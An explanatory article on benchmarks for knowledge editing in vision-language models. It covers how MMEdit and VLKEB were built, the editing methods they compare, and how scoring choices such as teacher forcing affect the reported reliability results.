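# Benchmarks for evaluating knowledge edits in vision-language models

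## What a knowledge edit is and how it is made

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text, usually a question about the image, and replies with text. Its answers depend on what it learned in training, some of which is wrong, out of date or private. Retraining the whole model to correct one answer would be far too expensive. A knowledge edit is a targeted change that makes the trained model give a new answer to a chosen image and question without retraining, ideally leaving its other answers unchanged. Researchers measure how well such edits work with benchmarks, which are collections of edits with test questions attached. The two main ones are MMEdit, from *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023), and VLKEB, from the paper *VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

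### From image to answer

Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a connecting module (often called a projector) and a language model. In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe how these parts answer a question about an image. The vision encoder, typically a Vision Transformer, turns the image into a sequence of vectors $\mathbf{v} = [v_1, \dots, v_n]$, which are lists of numbers that represent the visual content. The connecting module converts these into vectors $\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{Proj}(\mathbf{v})$ of the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then receives $\mathbf{h}$ and the vectors for the question as one sequence and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on everything before it.

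So the language model receives only $\mathbf{h}$, not the picture itself. The connecting module can be as simple as a single linear layer. BLIP-2 uses a small transformer called the Q-Former, and MiniGPT-4 uses the same Q-Former followed by one projection layer.

Wu and colleagues also separate two kinds of knowledge in such a model. An image-entity binding links what an image shows to the person, place or thing the model identifies it as. An entity-entity relation is a fact that links two named things, such as a city and its state. A model needs both to identify the state of a city shown in a photo, and the two may depend on different parts of the network.

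Huang and colleagues test edits on five models. The last column of the table lists the part of each model they change when they edit the vision side by fine-tuning, which is explained below.

| Model | Vision encoder | Language model | Part altered on the vision side |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-OPT | ViT-g, 1 billion parameters | OPT-2.7B | Q-Former |
| MiniGPT-4 | ViT-g, 1 billion | Vicuna-7B | Q-Former |
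| LLaVA-1.5 | ViT-L, 0.3 billion | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | projector |
| Qwen-VL | ViT-G, 1.9 billion | Qwen-7B | a layer of the vision encoder |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | ViT-L, 0.3 billion | LLaMA-2-7B | vision encoder |

All five models date from 2023 and have fewer than ten billion parameters, so they are small and old by present standards. Researchers still usually test edits on them. For example, Wu and colleagues (2026) edit four of the five.

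### The edit itself

An edit in VLKEB has four ingredients: an image $i_e$, a question $x_e$, the original answer $y_e$ and the edit target $y'_e$, which is the answer the model should give afterwards. Write $f$ for the model and $\theta$ for its weights, the numbers that training has set. Before the edit,

$$f(i_e, x_e; \theta) = y_e,$$

and after it, with new weights $\theta'$,

$$f(i_e, x_e; \theta') = y'_e.$$

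Huang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of Wichita Falls, a city in Texas. When asked "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?", the unedited model correctly answers Wichita Falls. The edit is meant to change that answer to Fort Smith, Arkansas.

That target is deliberately false, which makes this a counterfactual edit. No developer would want such an edit in a working product, but it is useful in a test because a model that recognises Wichita Falls should not name Fort Smith unless the edit has had some effect. Most edits in MMEdit instead correct mistakes. Cheng and colleagues took the benchmark's edits from questions and captions on which BLIP2-OPT had done badly, and their example is a model that mistakes a barrier for a ladder.

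### Methods that change the weights

The benchmarks compare six methods. Two are versions of fine-tuning, a general training technique, with one applied to the language layers and the other to the vision side. Researchers devised the other four (KE, MEND, SERAC and IKE) for text-only models and later adapted them to images. KE, MEND and both versions of fine-tuning literally produce a new $\theta'$.

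Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the one example that needs to change. The loss, $-\log p_\theta(y'_e \mid i_e, x_e)$, is large when the model gives the edit target a low probability. The gradient of this loss gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would raise the loss. An optimiser moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

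In the language-side version, Huang and colleagues change only the last layer of the language model, just before the output, in 10 to 20 steps. The photograph of Wichita Falls still goes through the vision encoder, the connecting module and nearly all of the language model exactly as before. When they test a single edit, they save that layer's weights first and restore them afterwards, so the next edit starts from the original model.

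The vision-side version freezes the language model and trains a part that comes before it. The language model then receives different vectors for the same photograph, and its unchanged weights have to turn them into "Fort Smith". The name "vision-side" is slightly imprecise, because in three of the five models the edit changes the connecting module, not the vision encoder.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit. The model learns that example too narrowly, and its answers to unrelated questions can change as well. KE and MEND try to avoid this by training a second network in advance to compute a better weight change than the raw gradient would give.

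De Cao, Aziz and Titov published KE (Knowledge Editor) for text-only models in 2021. Its second network is a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence in both directions. It takes the gradient and a description of the edit, which consists of the question, the old answer and the new answer, and outputs a change to the weights of the language model's last layer or last three layers. The description contains no image, so the image can affect the update only through the gradient.

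MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) also transforms the gradient, but exploits its structure. The difficulty is size. A layer's weights form a matrix, and in a large model this may have about $10^4$ rows and as many columns, which makes a hundred million entries. A network that took in one such matrix and put out another would be impracticably large. But for a single token the gradient of a layer $\ell$ is always the product of two vectors,

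$$\nabla_{W_\ell} L = \delta_{\ell+1}\, u_\ell^\top,$$

where $u_\ell$ is the input to the layer and $\delta_{\ell+1}$ measures how the loss responds to the layer's output. For a whole sequence the gradient is the sum of such products, one for each token. MEND therefore needs to handle only the two vectors, some twenty thousand numbers instead of a hundred million. A small editor network turns them into a new pair, $\tilde{u}_\ell$ and $\tilde{\delta}_{\ell+1}$, and the edited weights for one token's contribution are

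$$\tilde{W}_\ell = W_\ell - \alpha_\ell\, \tilde{\delta}_{\ell+1} \tilde{u}_\ell^\top,$$

with a step size $\alpha_\ell$ that MEND also learns. Before any training the editor network returns its two vectors unchanged. MEND thus begins as a plain fine-tuning step and learns how to depart from it.

MEND learns this from a large set of practice edits. For each one, it applies its weight change and then checks the edited model with two losses. The first, $L_e$, is high if the model fails to give the edit target for an equivalent input, such as a rephrased question. The second, $L_{loc}$, is high if the edit has changed the model's probabilities for an unrelated input. $L_{loc}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training minimises $c\,L_e + L_{loc}$, where $c$ sets the balance between the two losses. A recent medical application,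 *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), sets $c$ to 1 and uses three unrelated inputs for each edit.

Training MEND takes a long time (Huang and colleagues ran 40,000 iterations or more for each model), but each edit afterwards is quick, requiring one forward pass through the model, one backward pass to compute the gradient, and one update. In VLKEB, the update changes the last three layers of the language model. MEND's training uses rephrased and unrelated inputs similar to those in the later tests, while fine-tuning includes no such training beforehand.

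### Methods that leave the weights alone

SERAC and IKE do not touch $\theta$ at all. With them, "the edited model" means the original model together with something added around it.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, designed SERAC because they suspected that gradients carry too little information about which other inputs an edit should affect. SERAC splits the problem in two, asking separately when an answer should change and how. It has three components:

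- an edit memory, which stores each edit as it stands, for example the question about the photograph with the answer "Fort Smith, Arkansas";
- a scope classifier, a small network that estimates the probability that a new input falls under a stored edit;
- a counterfactual model, a separate language model that answers the new input on the assumption that the stored edit is true.

When a new input $x'$ arrives, the classifier compares it with every edit in the memory and picks the one with the highest probability, $\beta$. If $\beta$ is below 0.5, the original model answers. Otherwise, the counterfactual model receives the stored edit along with $x'$ and answers. A question about which city the photograph shows should therefore go to the counterfactual model, while a question about a television series should go to the original model.

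The classifier and the counterfactual model train separately. The classifier learns from pairs of an edit and an input, labeled 1 if the edit should affect the input and 0 if not. The counterfactual model learns to produce the right post-edit answer from an edit and an affected input.

For VLKEB, Huang and colleagues trained the classifier from BERT, a model that reads only text. The classifier therefore has to decide from the wording of the question, even when the edit concerns a picture. They generally use the same language model that the vision-language model contains as the counterfactual model, but for BLIP2-OPT their settings list a much smaller relative, OPT-125M.

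IKE, or In-Context Knowledge Editing, puts the new fact into the prompt and needs no second network to make the edit. It relies on language models' ability to follow examples in their input. Zheng and colleagues proposed it for text-only models in 2023. In the Wichita Falls case, the prompt contains the label "New Fact", the edited question and the answer "Fort Smith, Arkansas", followed by the question the model is to answer.

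IKE puts demonstrations before the new fact. These are worked examples of other facts, with questions that the model should answer in accordance with them. Huang and colleagues use 32. A retrieval program finds them in the benchmark's training set by comparing sentence embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence. Cheng and colleagues describe placing the most similar demonstration last, nearest to the new fact. IKE has no classifier like SERAC's, so the new fact goes before every test question, related or not, and the model itself must determine whether the fact applies.

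### Which answers should change

An edit should nearly always affect more than the one question in it. In the SERAC paper, Mitchell and colleagues use "edit scope" for the set of inputs whose right answer the edit changes. In their example, a text-only model is edited to give Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. "Who is the UK PM?" is in scope, and so is the true-or-false question whether Theresa May holds the office, although its answer is "false" and not "Boris Johnson". They call inputs like the second question hard in-scope, because answering them correctly requires reasoning from the edit. A hard out-of-scope input resembles the edit but is unrelated to it. For example, after an edit about the type of the naval vessel USS Lawrence, the answer to the same question about USS Sumner should not change.

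The scope of an edit is harder to define for images. In VLKEB, a rephrased question about the photograph of Wichita Falls is in scope, and so is a different photograph of Wichita Falls, which the edited model should also identify as Fort Smith. The benchmark's designers chose this scope; an edit could also relabel a single photograph and leave the others unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, and they use the examples in a dataset to define it. Questions that mention Wichita Falls by name, with no picture, are out of scope because the edit concerns what the image shows, as Wu and colleagues stress, and facts about the city should stay the same.

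Four criteria follow from this. In the Wichita Falls case, Huang and colleagues test them with these questions:

- Reliability is success on the edited input itself: "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?" should now get the answer Fort Smith.
- Generality is success on close variants, either a rephrased question or another image of the same thing: "Which city is featured in the image?" should also get Fort Smith.
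- Locality is the stability of answers outside the scope: "When did Prison Break season 4 come out?" should get whatever answer it got before.
- Portability is success on questions that combine the edit with other facts: "In which state is the location in the image situated?" should get Arkansas, no longer Texas.

Generality and locality each have a text version and an image version. For image locality, the model gets an unrelated picture with its own question, in this case about a city that straddles a state line.

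Reliability, generality and locality predate the editing of vision-language models. Mitchell and colleagues defined all three for text-only models in their 2021 paper on MEND, illustrating them respectively with a question about who is prime minister, a rephrasing of that question, and an unrelated question about which team Messi plays for. Cheng and colleagues extended all three to images in MMEdit. Portability was also used for text-only editing before Huang and colleagues extended it to images in VLKEB.

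## How MMEdit and VLKEB were built

Testing an edit on all four criteria requires a reworded question, a second picture, some unrelated material and a question that combines the edit with another fact. Cheng and colleagues built MMEdit from existing sets of questions and captions, and used AI models to produce the rewordings and second pictures. Huang and colleagues based VLKEB on a knowledge graph with photographs attached. These sources largely determine what each benchmark can test.

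### MMEdit: correcting a model's mistakes

MMEdit has two parts, one in which the model answers questions about pictures and one in which it writes captions. The questions come from VQAv2, a large collection of questions about photographs with human answers. The captions come from COCO Caption, which pairs photographs with short human descriptions. Cheng and colleagues searched the evaluation portions of both datasets for items on which BLIP2-OPT had done badly and turned each into an edit, using the existing human answer or caption as the target.

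This gave 6,346 training edits and 2,093 test edits for questions, and 2,849 and 1,000 for captions. Methods that need practice edits or demonstrations use the training edits.

To test text generality, Cheng and colleagues had the language model ChatGLM reword each question. It did less well with caption prompts, which are so short (such as "a photo of") that there is little to rephrase, so they wrote 20 prompts by hand and substituted one at random. In *ComprehendEdit*, a later benchmark, Ma, Hong and colleagues complain that the reworded questions vary too little, and give the example of "Is there a tree in front of the building?" becoming "What is the status of the tree in relation to the building?" A worse fault is that the second question presupposes the tree, so it can't be answered with "yes", as the first can.

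The out-of-scope items, which both parts of MMEdit use, come from two further datasets. The 4,289 text-only questions are from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search-engine queries that the MEND paper had already used for the same purpose. The 5,046 questions with pictures are from OK-VQA, whose questions require knowledge beyond what the picture shows. An OK-VQA question usually has nothing in common with the edit, and Ma and colleagues object that such unrelated questions cannot reveal damage to knowledge close to the edit.

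### Generated or real test pictures

Testing image generality requires a second picture for which the edit target is still the right answer. COCO does not supply a second photograph of the same scene, so Cheng and colleagues generated one by giving the COCO caption to Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model. Huang and colleagues count 12,288 synthetic images in MMEdit, one for each edit. The method takes little effort and works for any photograph that has a caption.

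A caption summarises a picture, so a new picture generated from it can be relied on to preserve only what the caption mentions, if that. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues show an MMEdit item with the question "How many fruits are on the plate?" and the answer 7. A caption about a plate of fruit need not give the number, and even if it did, image generators of that period were poor at drawing a stated number of objects. If the generated plate holds five, the benchmark still expects "7", so it passes a method that makes the model answer "7" to any picture of fruit and fails one that leaves the model able to count. The slides also show a generated picture that does not match its own caption, about a white ornate seat in a decorated room with a television. Huang and colleagues give examples of such flaws but do not say how common they are, so it is hard to say how far they distort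 MMEdit's scores.

Ma and colleagues repeat the criticism about shifting content, but they cite Huang and colleagues for it, so it is not a second independent finding. They address the problem by returning to real data. After an edit, they test the model on other items from the same source dataset, separating those the unedited model got wrong from those it got right. All the pictures are therefore real, and the answers come with the dataset. However, these items are much less closely related to the edit. If an edit corrects "eagle" to "parrot" for one photograph, there is little reason to expect the model to correct an unrelated mistake, so a low score on such items does not show that the edit generalised badly.

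VLKEB uses a real photograph as its second image. This is possible because its edits concern named things, such as Wichita Falls, that many people have photographed. A count of the pieces of fruit on a particular plate, by contrast, applies only to that picture. The choice between generated and real images is therefore partly a choice about what kind of knowledge to edit.

### VLKEB's entities and photographs

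A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Andre Braugher, birthPlace, Chicago). The subjects and objects are called entities. VLKEB takes its entities from a collection of graphs with pictures described in *MMKG*. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) built the collection mainly to test programs that predict missing facts or recognise the same entity in two graphs.

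VLKEB uses two of the three graphs in MMKG, FB15K and DB15K. FB15K is a sample of Freebase, a large general database, and has 14,951 entities, 1,345 relations and 592,213 triples. DB15K is its counterpart from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and has 14,777 entities but only 279 relations and 99,028 triples. Links between the two graphs identify 12,846 entities that appear in both.

Liu and colleagues collected the photographs with a web crawler run on Google Images, Bing and Yahoo. The main difficulty was ambiguous names. Freebase has two entities labelled "Paris", for example, and a search for the name alone mixes up their pictures. Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of query on ambiguous names and found that the entity's Wikipedia address, which usually includes a clarification such as the region, worked best. They kept the 20 top-ranked images from each search engine,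 then discarded corrupted, poor and duplicate images, as well as any with a side shorter than 224 pixels or with one side more than two and a half times the other. This left an average of 55.8 pictures per entity. The label on each picture still depends mostly on a search engine's ranking, so a picture returned for Paris, Texas, may show something else.

Huang and colleagues therefore checked the photographs again. They downloaded those whose URLs still worked and removed duplicates. They then used the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with descriptions, to turn each remaining picture into a vector, and compared the vectors to measure how similar pictures of the same entity were. A human checker viewed the high-similarity pairs side by side and accepted those that showed the same entity from a different angle or with a different appearance. Each accepted pair supplies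 the picture used in the edit and the second picture used to test image generality.

The check makes the labels more trustworthy, but the filter before it favours photographs that look alike, so VLKEB's second photograph tends to closely resemble the first. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured this resemblance on 2,000 VLKEB edits with SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP. The cosine similarity between the two photographs' vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, averaged 0.853. It averaged 0.756 in their own benchmark of dishes, instruments and other cultural concepts. Some of this gap has nothing to do with the filter, because two photographs of one bridge resemble each other more than photographs of two different instruments of the same type.

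For image locality, Huang and colleagues used the entities left over from this selection, picking photographs that resemble the edited ones. The questions are also worded like those in the edits. An unrelated item in VLKEB can therefore look and read much like the edit, which makes it a harder test than MMEdit's random OK-VQA items. They kept NQ for text locality, so Ma and colleagues' objection about distance still applies there.

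### Finding a suitable false answer

Every VLKEB edit replaces one entity with another. The replacement has to be of the same type, since telling a model that a photograph of Wichita Falls shows a saxophonist would make nonsense of the question "Which city is featured in the image?" Huang and colleagues automated the choice by comparing relations. If $R(e)$ is the set of relations that entity $e$ has in FB15K, then two entities are similar to the degree that these sets overlap:

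$$w(e, e') = |R(e) \cap R(e')|.$$

The score depends only on the kinds of relation, not on what they point to. For example, two cities that each have a state and a time zone score equally well whether or not they are in the same state.

The next step is a maximum weight bipartite matching. Imagine all the entities written out twice, in a left column and a right column, with a line from every entity on the left to every other entity on the right. Each line carries the weight $w$. A matching is a selection of lines in which no entity in either column has more than one line, and the algorithm finds the matching with the greatest total weight:

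$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{e} w(e, \pi(e)),$$

where $\pi(e)$ is the partner of $e$. This differs from giving each entity its own most similar partner. A famous entity with hundreds of relations overlaps with nearly everything, and would turn up as the false answer in a large share of the edits. The matching lets it serve only once, at the price that some entities get their second or tenth choice.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote the questions. It was told to take an entity's name and return two questions with that name as the answer. For Denton, Texas, the sample pair is "What city of Texas is depicted in the image?" and "Which Texas city is seen in the picture?" After a manual review to check that questions and answers match, one question is used for the edit and the other to test text generality.

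GPT-3.5 worked from the name alone, without the photograph or the false answer, so its questions can conflict with the target. For example, a question that mentions Texas suits Denton but would clash with a target in Arkansas, which is possible because the matching ensures only that the target is a city.

### From the graph to a test question

The appendix to VLKEB shows the last stages of constructing one portability item. The original entity, the singer Christina Aguilera, is matched with another singer, Katy Perry. After the edit, the model should identify the person in Aguilera's photograph as Perry and answer further questions about that person based on facts about Perry.

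The material for those questions comes from DB15K. Huang and colleagues look for a chain of triples that starts from the new entity, with the object of each triple serving as the subject of the next. For Perry they have

$$\text{Katy Perry} \xrightarrow{\text{spouse}} \text{Russell Brand} \xrightarrow{\text{birthPlace}} \text{United Kingdom} \xrightarrow{\text{language}} \text{English language}.$$

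Each arrow is a hop, so this chain makes a three-hop question. GPT-4 Turbo receives the chain with two handwritten examples and an instruction to ask about the person in the picture without naming anyone or anything in the chain. In the printed example, the model returned a question about which country is associated with the birthplace of that person's spouse, with "English language" as the answer.

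That answer is wrong because English is not a country. A model that had learned the edit and followed every hop would say "United Kingdom" and be marked wrong. Huang and colleagues present the item as an example of how questions are generated, so it may not have reached the released data in this form, but it shows how easily a generated question can lose its last hop. The facts are another weak point. Perry and Brand divorced in 2012, and MMKG takes its DBpedia triples from an October 2016 release, so a model with more accurate information than the graph could also be marked wrong.

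Other examples work as intended. In one edit the target is the actor Andre Braugher, and the questions get longer as follows:

- One hop asks for the city where the person in the picture was born (Chicago).
- Two hops ask where his alma mater, the Juilliard School, is located (New York City).
- Three hops ask for the time zone of that city (Eastern).
- Four hops go from his residence in Chicago to the United States, then to its largest city, then to that city's time zone (Eastern again).

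VLKEB has 4,819 such questions, all for the test edits: 1,278 with one hop, 1,238 with two, 1,193 with three and 1,110 with four. They draw on 57 relations, such as birthplace, spouse, currency and parent company. In total, the benchmark has 8,174 edits and 18,434 images. Of the images, 8,172 go with the edits, 6,627 are used to test image generality and 3,635 are used to test image locality.

| | MMEdit, questions | MMEdit, captions | VLKEB |
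|---|---|---|---|
| Training edits | 6,346 | 2,849 | 5,000 |
| Test edits | 2,093 | 1,000 | 3,174 |
| Edit target | annotator's answer | annotator's caption | name of a similar entity |
| Second picture | generated from a caption | generated from a caption | real photograph |
| Out-of-scope pictures | OK-VQA | OK-VQA | photographs similar to the edited one |
| Portability questions | none | none | 4,819 |

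MMEdit has zeros for portability because its source datasets, VQAv2 and COCO, do not connect their answers to other facts. An answer such as "7", for example, has no birthplace or time zone.

### Should an edit teach something false?

MMEdit's targets are meant to be true, while VLKEB's are deliberately false. Nikandrou and colleagues object to false targets because they can leave the right answers undefined. In their example, a counterfactual edit might relabel pictures of the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, as "oboe". It is then unclear what the edited model should output for a picture of an actual oboe.

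After an edit relabels another instrument as an oboe, "oboe" still seems the obvious answer for a picture of a real oboe. A benchmark could make this a rule by treating pictures of real oboes as out of scope, so that their answers stay the same. The model would then have to use one name for two instruments it could previously tell apart, and it is unclear which facts should apply to each, such as whether oboes are now played at South Indian weddings. If "oboe" means only the relabelled instrument, the real oboe needs a new name, which the edit does not provide. The same problem arises with cities. After the Wichita Falls edit, two different places count as Fort Smith, and VLKEB has no test designed to check the model's answers about a photograph of the real one.

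Correcting a mistake the model actually makes avoids these problems. If a model calls a nadaswaram an oboe and the edit fixes this, the answer for real oboes is still "oboe" and no other answer has to change. Nikandrou and colleagues build their edits this way, and add that the target answer then matches the image.

The case for counterfactual edits is mostly practical, because a test set built from one model's mistakes may not suit another model. MMEdit uses mistakes made by BLIP2-OPT. A stronger model may already know many of the answers, so an edit can count as successful without changing the model's answer. This problem did not appear in Cheng and colleagues' own experiments, where unedited MiniGPT-4 also scored zero by exact match on BLIP2-OPT's mistakes, but MiniGPT-4 shares BLIP-2's vision components and exact match is a strict measure. For current models, the mistakes have to be collected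 afresh. Nikandrou and colleagues did this for three models and got a different test set for each, with 871, 864 and 796 edits. Any two of these sets share 90 to 94 per cent of their combined contents, yet they still base their conclusions on comparisons of methods within one model rather than across models.

Counterfactual edits don't need to be collected this way, because no model should already give the false target. The same 3,174 test edits therefore work for any model. Nikandrou and colleagues accept that counterfactual datasets are model-agnostic and say they are suited to simulating updates, where a fact has changed.

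A counterfactual edit is supposed to overwrite something the model knows, but none of VLKEB's construction steps tests whether the model recognises the original entity. If BLIP2-OPT doesn't recognise Wichita Falls, the edit adds an answer rather than replacing one, which may be easier. A benchmark could test recognition first and report results separately for recognised and unrecognised entities, but that would bring back a different test set for each model.

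The oboe objection is also narrower than an objection to false answers. It applies because VLKEB's edits give an entity a name that already belongs to something else. If a stadium changes its name, a model that knows the old name needs an update that looks just like a VLKEB edit, with the same photograph and a new answer, but no contradiction follows because no other stadium already has the new name. Huang and colleagues could have avoided the problem by inventing names, but DB15K has no facts about an invented city, such as its state or time zone, from which to write the portability questions.

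## Reliability: whether the edited input gets the new answer

Reliability, or success on the edited input itself, is the least demanding of the four criteria. Cheng and colleagues define reliability as an average over all the edits in a test set:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{ f(i_k, x_k; \theta'_k) = y'_k \}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of edits, and the subscript $k$ marks the image, question, edited weights and target of the $k$-th edit. $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of edits that succeed. Huang and colleagues give an equivalent formula for VLKEB, except that their appendix prints $y_e$, the original answer, where the edit target belongs. As printed, the formula would count an edit that changed nothing as a success, so $y_e$ is surely a misprint.

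The formula doesn't specify how the tester gets an answer from the model or how close that answer must be to the target, and published scores depend heavily on both.

### Scoring one answer three ways

Suppose the target of the Wichita Falls edit consists of three tokens, "Fort", "Smith" and "Arkansas". A real tokeniser would probably split it into more tokens and include the comma. Suppose also that the edit has only partly worked, and the model outputs "Fort Worth, Texas" when it generates freely.

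Exact match requires the whole string to be right, so this answer scores 0. Token accuracy compares the two strings position by position. "Fort" is right and the other two tokens are wrong, so the answer scores 33 per cent.

In ordinary use, each token a model generates joins the input for the next one, so one wrong token can lead to others. With teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, whatever the model predicted. Here the model correctly predicts "Fort", then wrongly predicts "Worth". The tester replaces "Worth" with "Smith", and the model correctly predicts "Arkansas", as it might well have done without any edit, since its training data covered the city. Token accuracy is 67 per cent, even though in ordinary use the model would answer that the photograph shows Fort Worth.

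Teacher forcing is appealing because it is fast. All the inputs are known in advance, so one pass through the model scores the whole answer. In a text-only study described below, scoring took 0.05 minutes with teacher forcing and 1.82 minutes without it.

Teacher forcing inflates token accuracy, because a model can get one token wrong and still be given the correct token as input when it predicts the next. It does not inflate an all-or-nothing score, as long as the model always outputs its most probable token and the tester ignores anything after the target's last token. If such a model gets every token right with teacher forcing, it also gets the first token right without it, so its input for the second token is the same, and so on to the end of the target.

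### MMEdit's results in 2023

Cheng and colleagues reported both exact match and token accuracy. These are their reliability scores on MMEdit's questions, in per cent:

| Method | BLIP2-OPT, exact match | BLIP2-OPT, tokens | MiniGPT-4, exact match | MiniGPT-4, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 60.56 | 60.98 | 36.3 | 72.52 |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 57.66 | 57.97 | 0.10 | 70.08 |
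| KE | 85.28 | 92.64 | 95.37 | 98.77 |
| IKE | 99.71 | 99.95 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SERAC | 99.90 | 99.97 | 99.90 | 99.96 |
| MEND | 98.51 | 99.40 | 96.20 | 98.80 |

SERAC, IKE and MEND almost never failed on BLIP2-OPT, while fine-tuning failed on about two edits in five. On MiniGPT-4, fine-tuning the last layer produced hardly any fully correct answers but got 70 per cent of the tokens right. An answer of $n$ tokens with one mistake scores $(n-1)/n$, so three-token answers with one mistake each would average 67 per cent. Many of the scored answers must therefore have been longer than three tokens, with perhaps a single token wrong, which is odd given that the dataset has answers like "7". Cheng and colleagues do not explain the gap between fully correct answers and correct tokens. A recurring error at one position, such as a wrong first token, would produce it.

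On BLIP2-OPT, the two scores for fine-tuning are almost equal, which suggests that most answers were either entirely right or entirely wrong. The questions and targets are the same for both models, but their language models split text into tokens differently, which may explain part of the contrast. This difference in tokenization also makes token accuracy hard to compare between models, because the same wrong answer can get different scores.

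The gap between the two scores is wider for captions because they are longer. MEND on BLIP2-OPT got 96.11 per cent of caption tokens right but only 80.00 per cent of whole captions. If mistakes were independent, a ten-token caption would be entirely right with probability $0.9611^{10} \approx 0.67$, so the mistakes must cluster somewhat. KE got 50.52 per cent of tokens and 0.30 per cent of whole captions right. Unedited BLIP2-OPT got 13.33 per cent of tokens right, presumably because captions share many common words, so about a quarter of KE's token score may come from those words.

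### Is the vision side harder to edit?

Cheng and colleagues also compared edits to different parts of the network. On BLIP2-OPT, MEND reached 99.4 per cent (the token accuracy in the table above) when it edited the language model, but only 65.2 per cent when it edited the vision module, here the Q-Former. They conclude that the vision module is harder to edit, and suggest this is because changing it only alters what the language model receives, while changing the last language layer directly affects the output.

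The explanation is plausible for MEND, but the fine-tuning results do not support it as a general rule. In the table above, fine-tuning the vision side did slightly better than fine-tuning the last language layer on BLIP2-OPT, and by exact match it did far better on MiniGPT-4. A year later, Huang and colleagues found vision-side fine-tuning ahead on three of their five models and behind on two, with every score above 97 per cent. The difficulty may therefore come less from the vision side than from MEND, which was designed for language models. Huang and colleagues applied MEND only to language layers, so VLKEB does not show whether this is right.

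### Near the ceiling on VLKEB

On VLKEB almost every method succeeds. Huang and colleagues report these reliability scores for single editing:

| Method | BLIP2-OPT | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language side | 99.75 | 99.60 | 99.59 | 97.92 | 99.21 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 99.33 | 100.0 | 99.80 | 100.0 | 97.24 |
| KE | 94.45 | 98.47 | 99.07 | 98.71 | 89.10 |
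| IKE | 99.47 | 99.98 | 99.99 | 99.01 | 99.98 |
| SERAC | 96.02 | 99.37 | 99.93 | 97.62 | 99.03 |
| MEND | 98.52 | 99.20 | 99.54 | 99.54 | 98.65 |

Twenty-seven of the thirty scores are above 97. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the test, which comes immediately after a single edit. SERAC's memory then holds only one item, and the test question repeats that item word for word, so there is no other item to confuse it with. With IKE, the model can copy the new answer from the prompt.

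For fine-tuning, the test is very nearly the training objective. The loss for a target with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is a sum over tokens,

$$-\log p(y'_e \mid i_e, x_e) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid i_e, x_e, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

and each term assumes the correct earlier tokens, just as teacher forcing does. Once the total falls below $\log 2$, every token of the target has a probability above one half, so it is the model's top choice and the edit passes under any of the three scoring rules. An optimiser that takes enough steps on one example will normally get there.

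Fine-tuning's low scores on MMEdit in 2023, 58 to 61 per cent, may reflect unsuitable training settings more than a limit of fine-tuning. The two benchmarks use different questions, but their training settings also differ. Cheng and colleagues list a fine-tuning learning rate, which sets the size of each step, as 0.00001. Huang and colleagues used a different optimiser and a rate twenty times larger on BLIP2-OPT and ten times larger on MiniGPT-4.

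### How the vision-language scores were computed

Neither benchmark paper states whether its scores come from teacher forcing, but two details in the VLKEB paper suggest that VLKEB's do. First, Huang and colleagues define reliability by whole answers, yet their table includes scores of 99.98 and 99.99. With 3,174 test edits, a single failure would lower the score to 99.97, so some answers must have earned partial credit, as they do under token accuracy. Second, Huang and colleagues explain that an unedited model can predict some "correct logits" in "a forward pass". Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token, and one pass yields them for a whole answer only if that answer is already in the input.

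If VLKEB does use teacher-forced token accuracy, the highest scores are still informative. When answers have at most five tokens, each wrong answer loses at least a fifth of a mark, so an average of 99.5 per cent means that at most 2.5 per cent of answers are wrong. By the argument given earlier, the rest would also be correct in free generation, at least up to the end of the target. Lower scores are much less informative. KE's 89.10 on mPLUG-Owl2 could mean that anywhere from 11 to 54 per cent of answers are wrong.

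Teacher-forced scoring stops at the last token of the target, so even a score of 100 per cent does not show what the model would have generated next. A model that answers "Fort Smith, Arkansas" and then adds that the picture shows Wichita Falls would pass.

### Scoring text-only edits under realistic conditions

The studies that have examined these problems closely all used text-only models. The most thorough, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested up to six methods, including MEND and a form of fine-tuning, on three language models of seven or eight billion parameters. It used a new dataset, QAEdit, with 19,249 edits taken from ordinary collections of factual questions, and two older editing datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact.

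The study scored every edit in two ways. The conventional method used the question alone as the prompt, applied teacher forcing, stopped at the length of the target and computed token accuracy. The realistic method added an instruction before the question, let the model generate until it stopped on its own, and used another language model to judge the answer. Switching from the conventional to the realistic method lowered average reliability on QAEdit from 95.6 to 38.9 per cent. Reliability also fell from 95.6 to 43.8 per cent on ZsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent on CounterFact, so the new dataset, QAEdit, was not the main cause of the drop.

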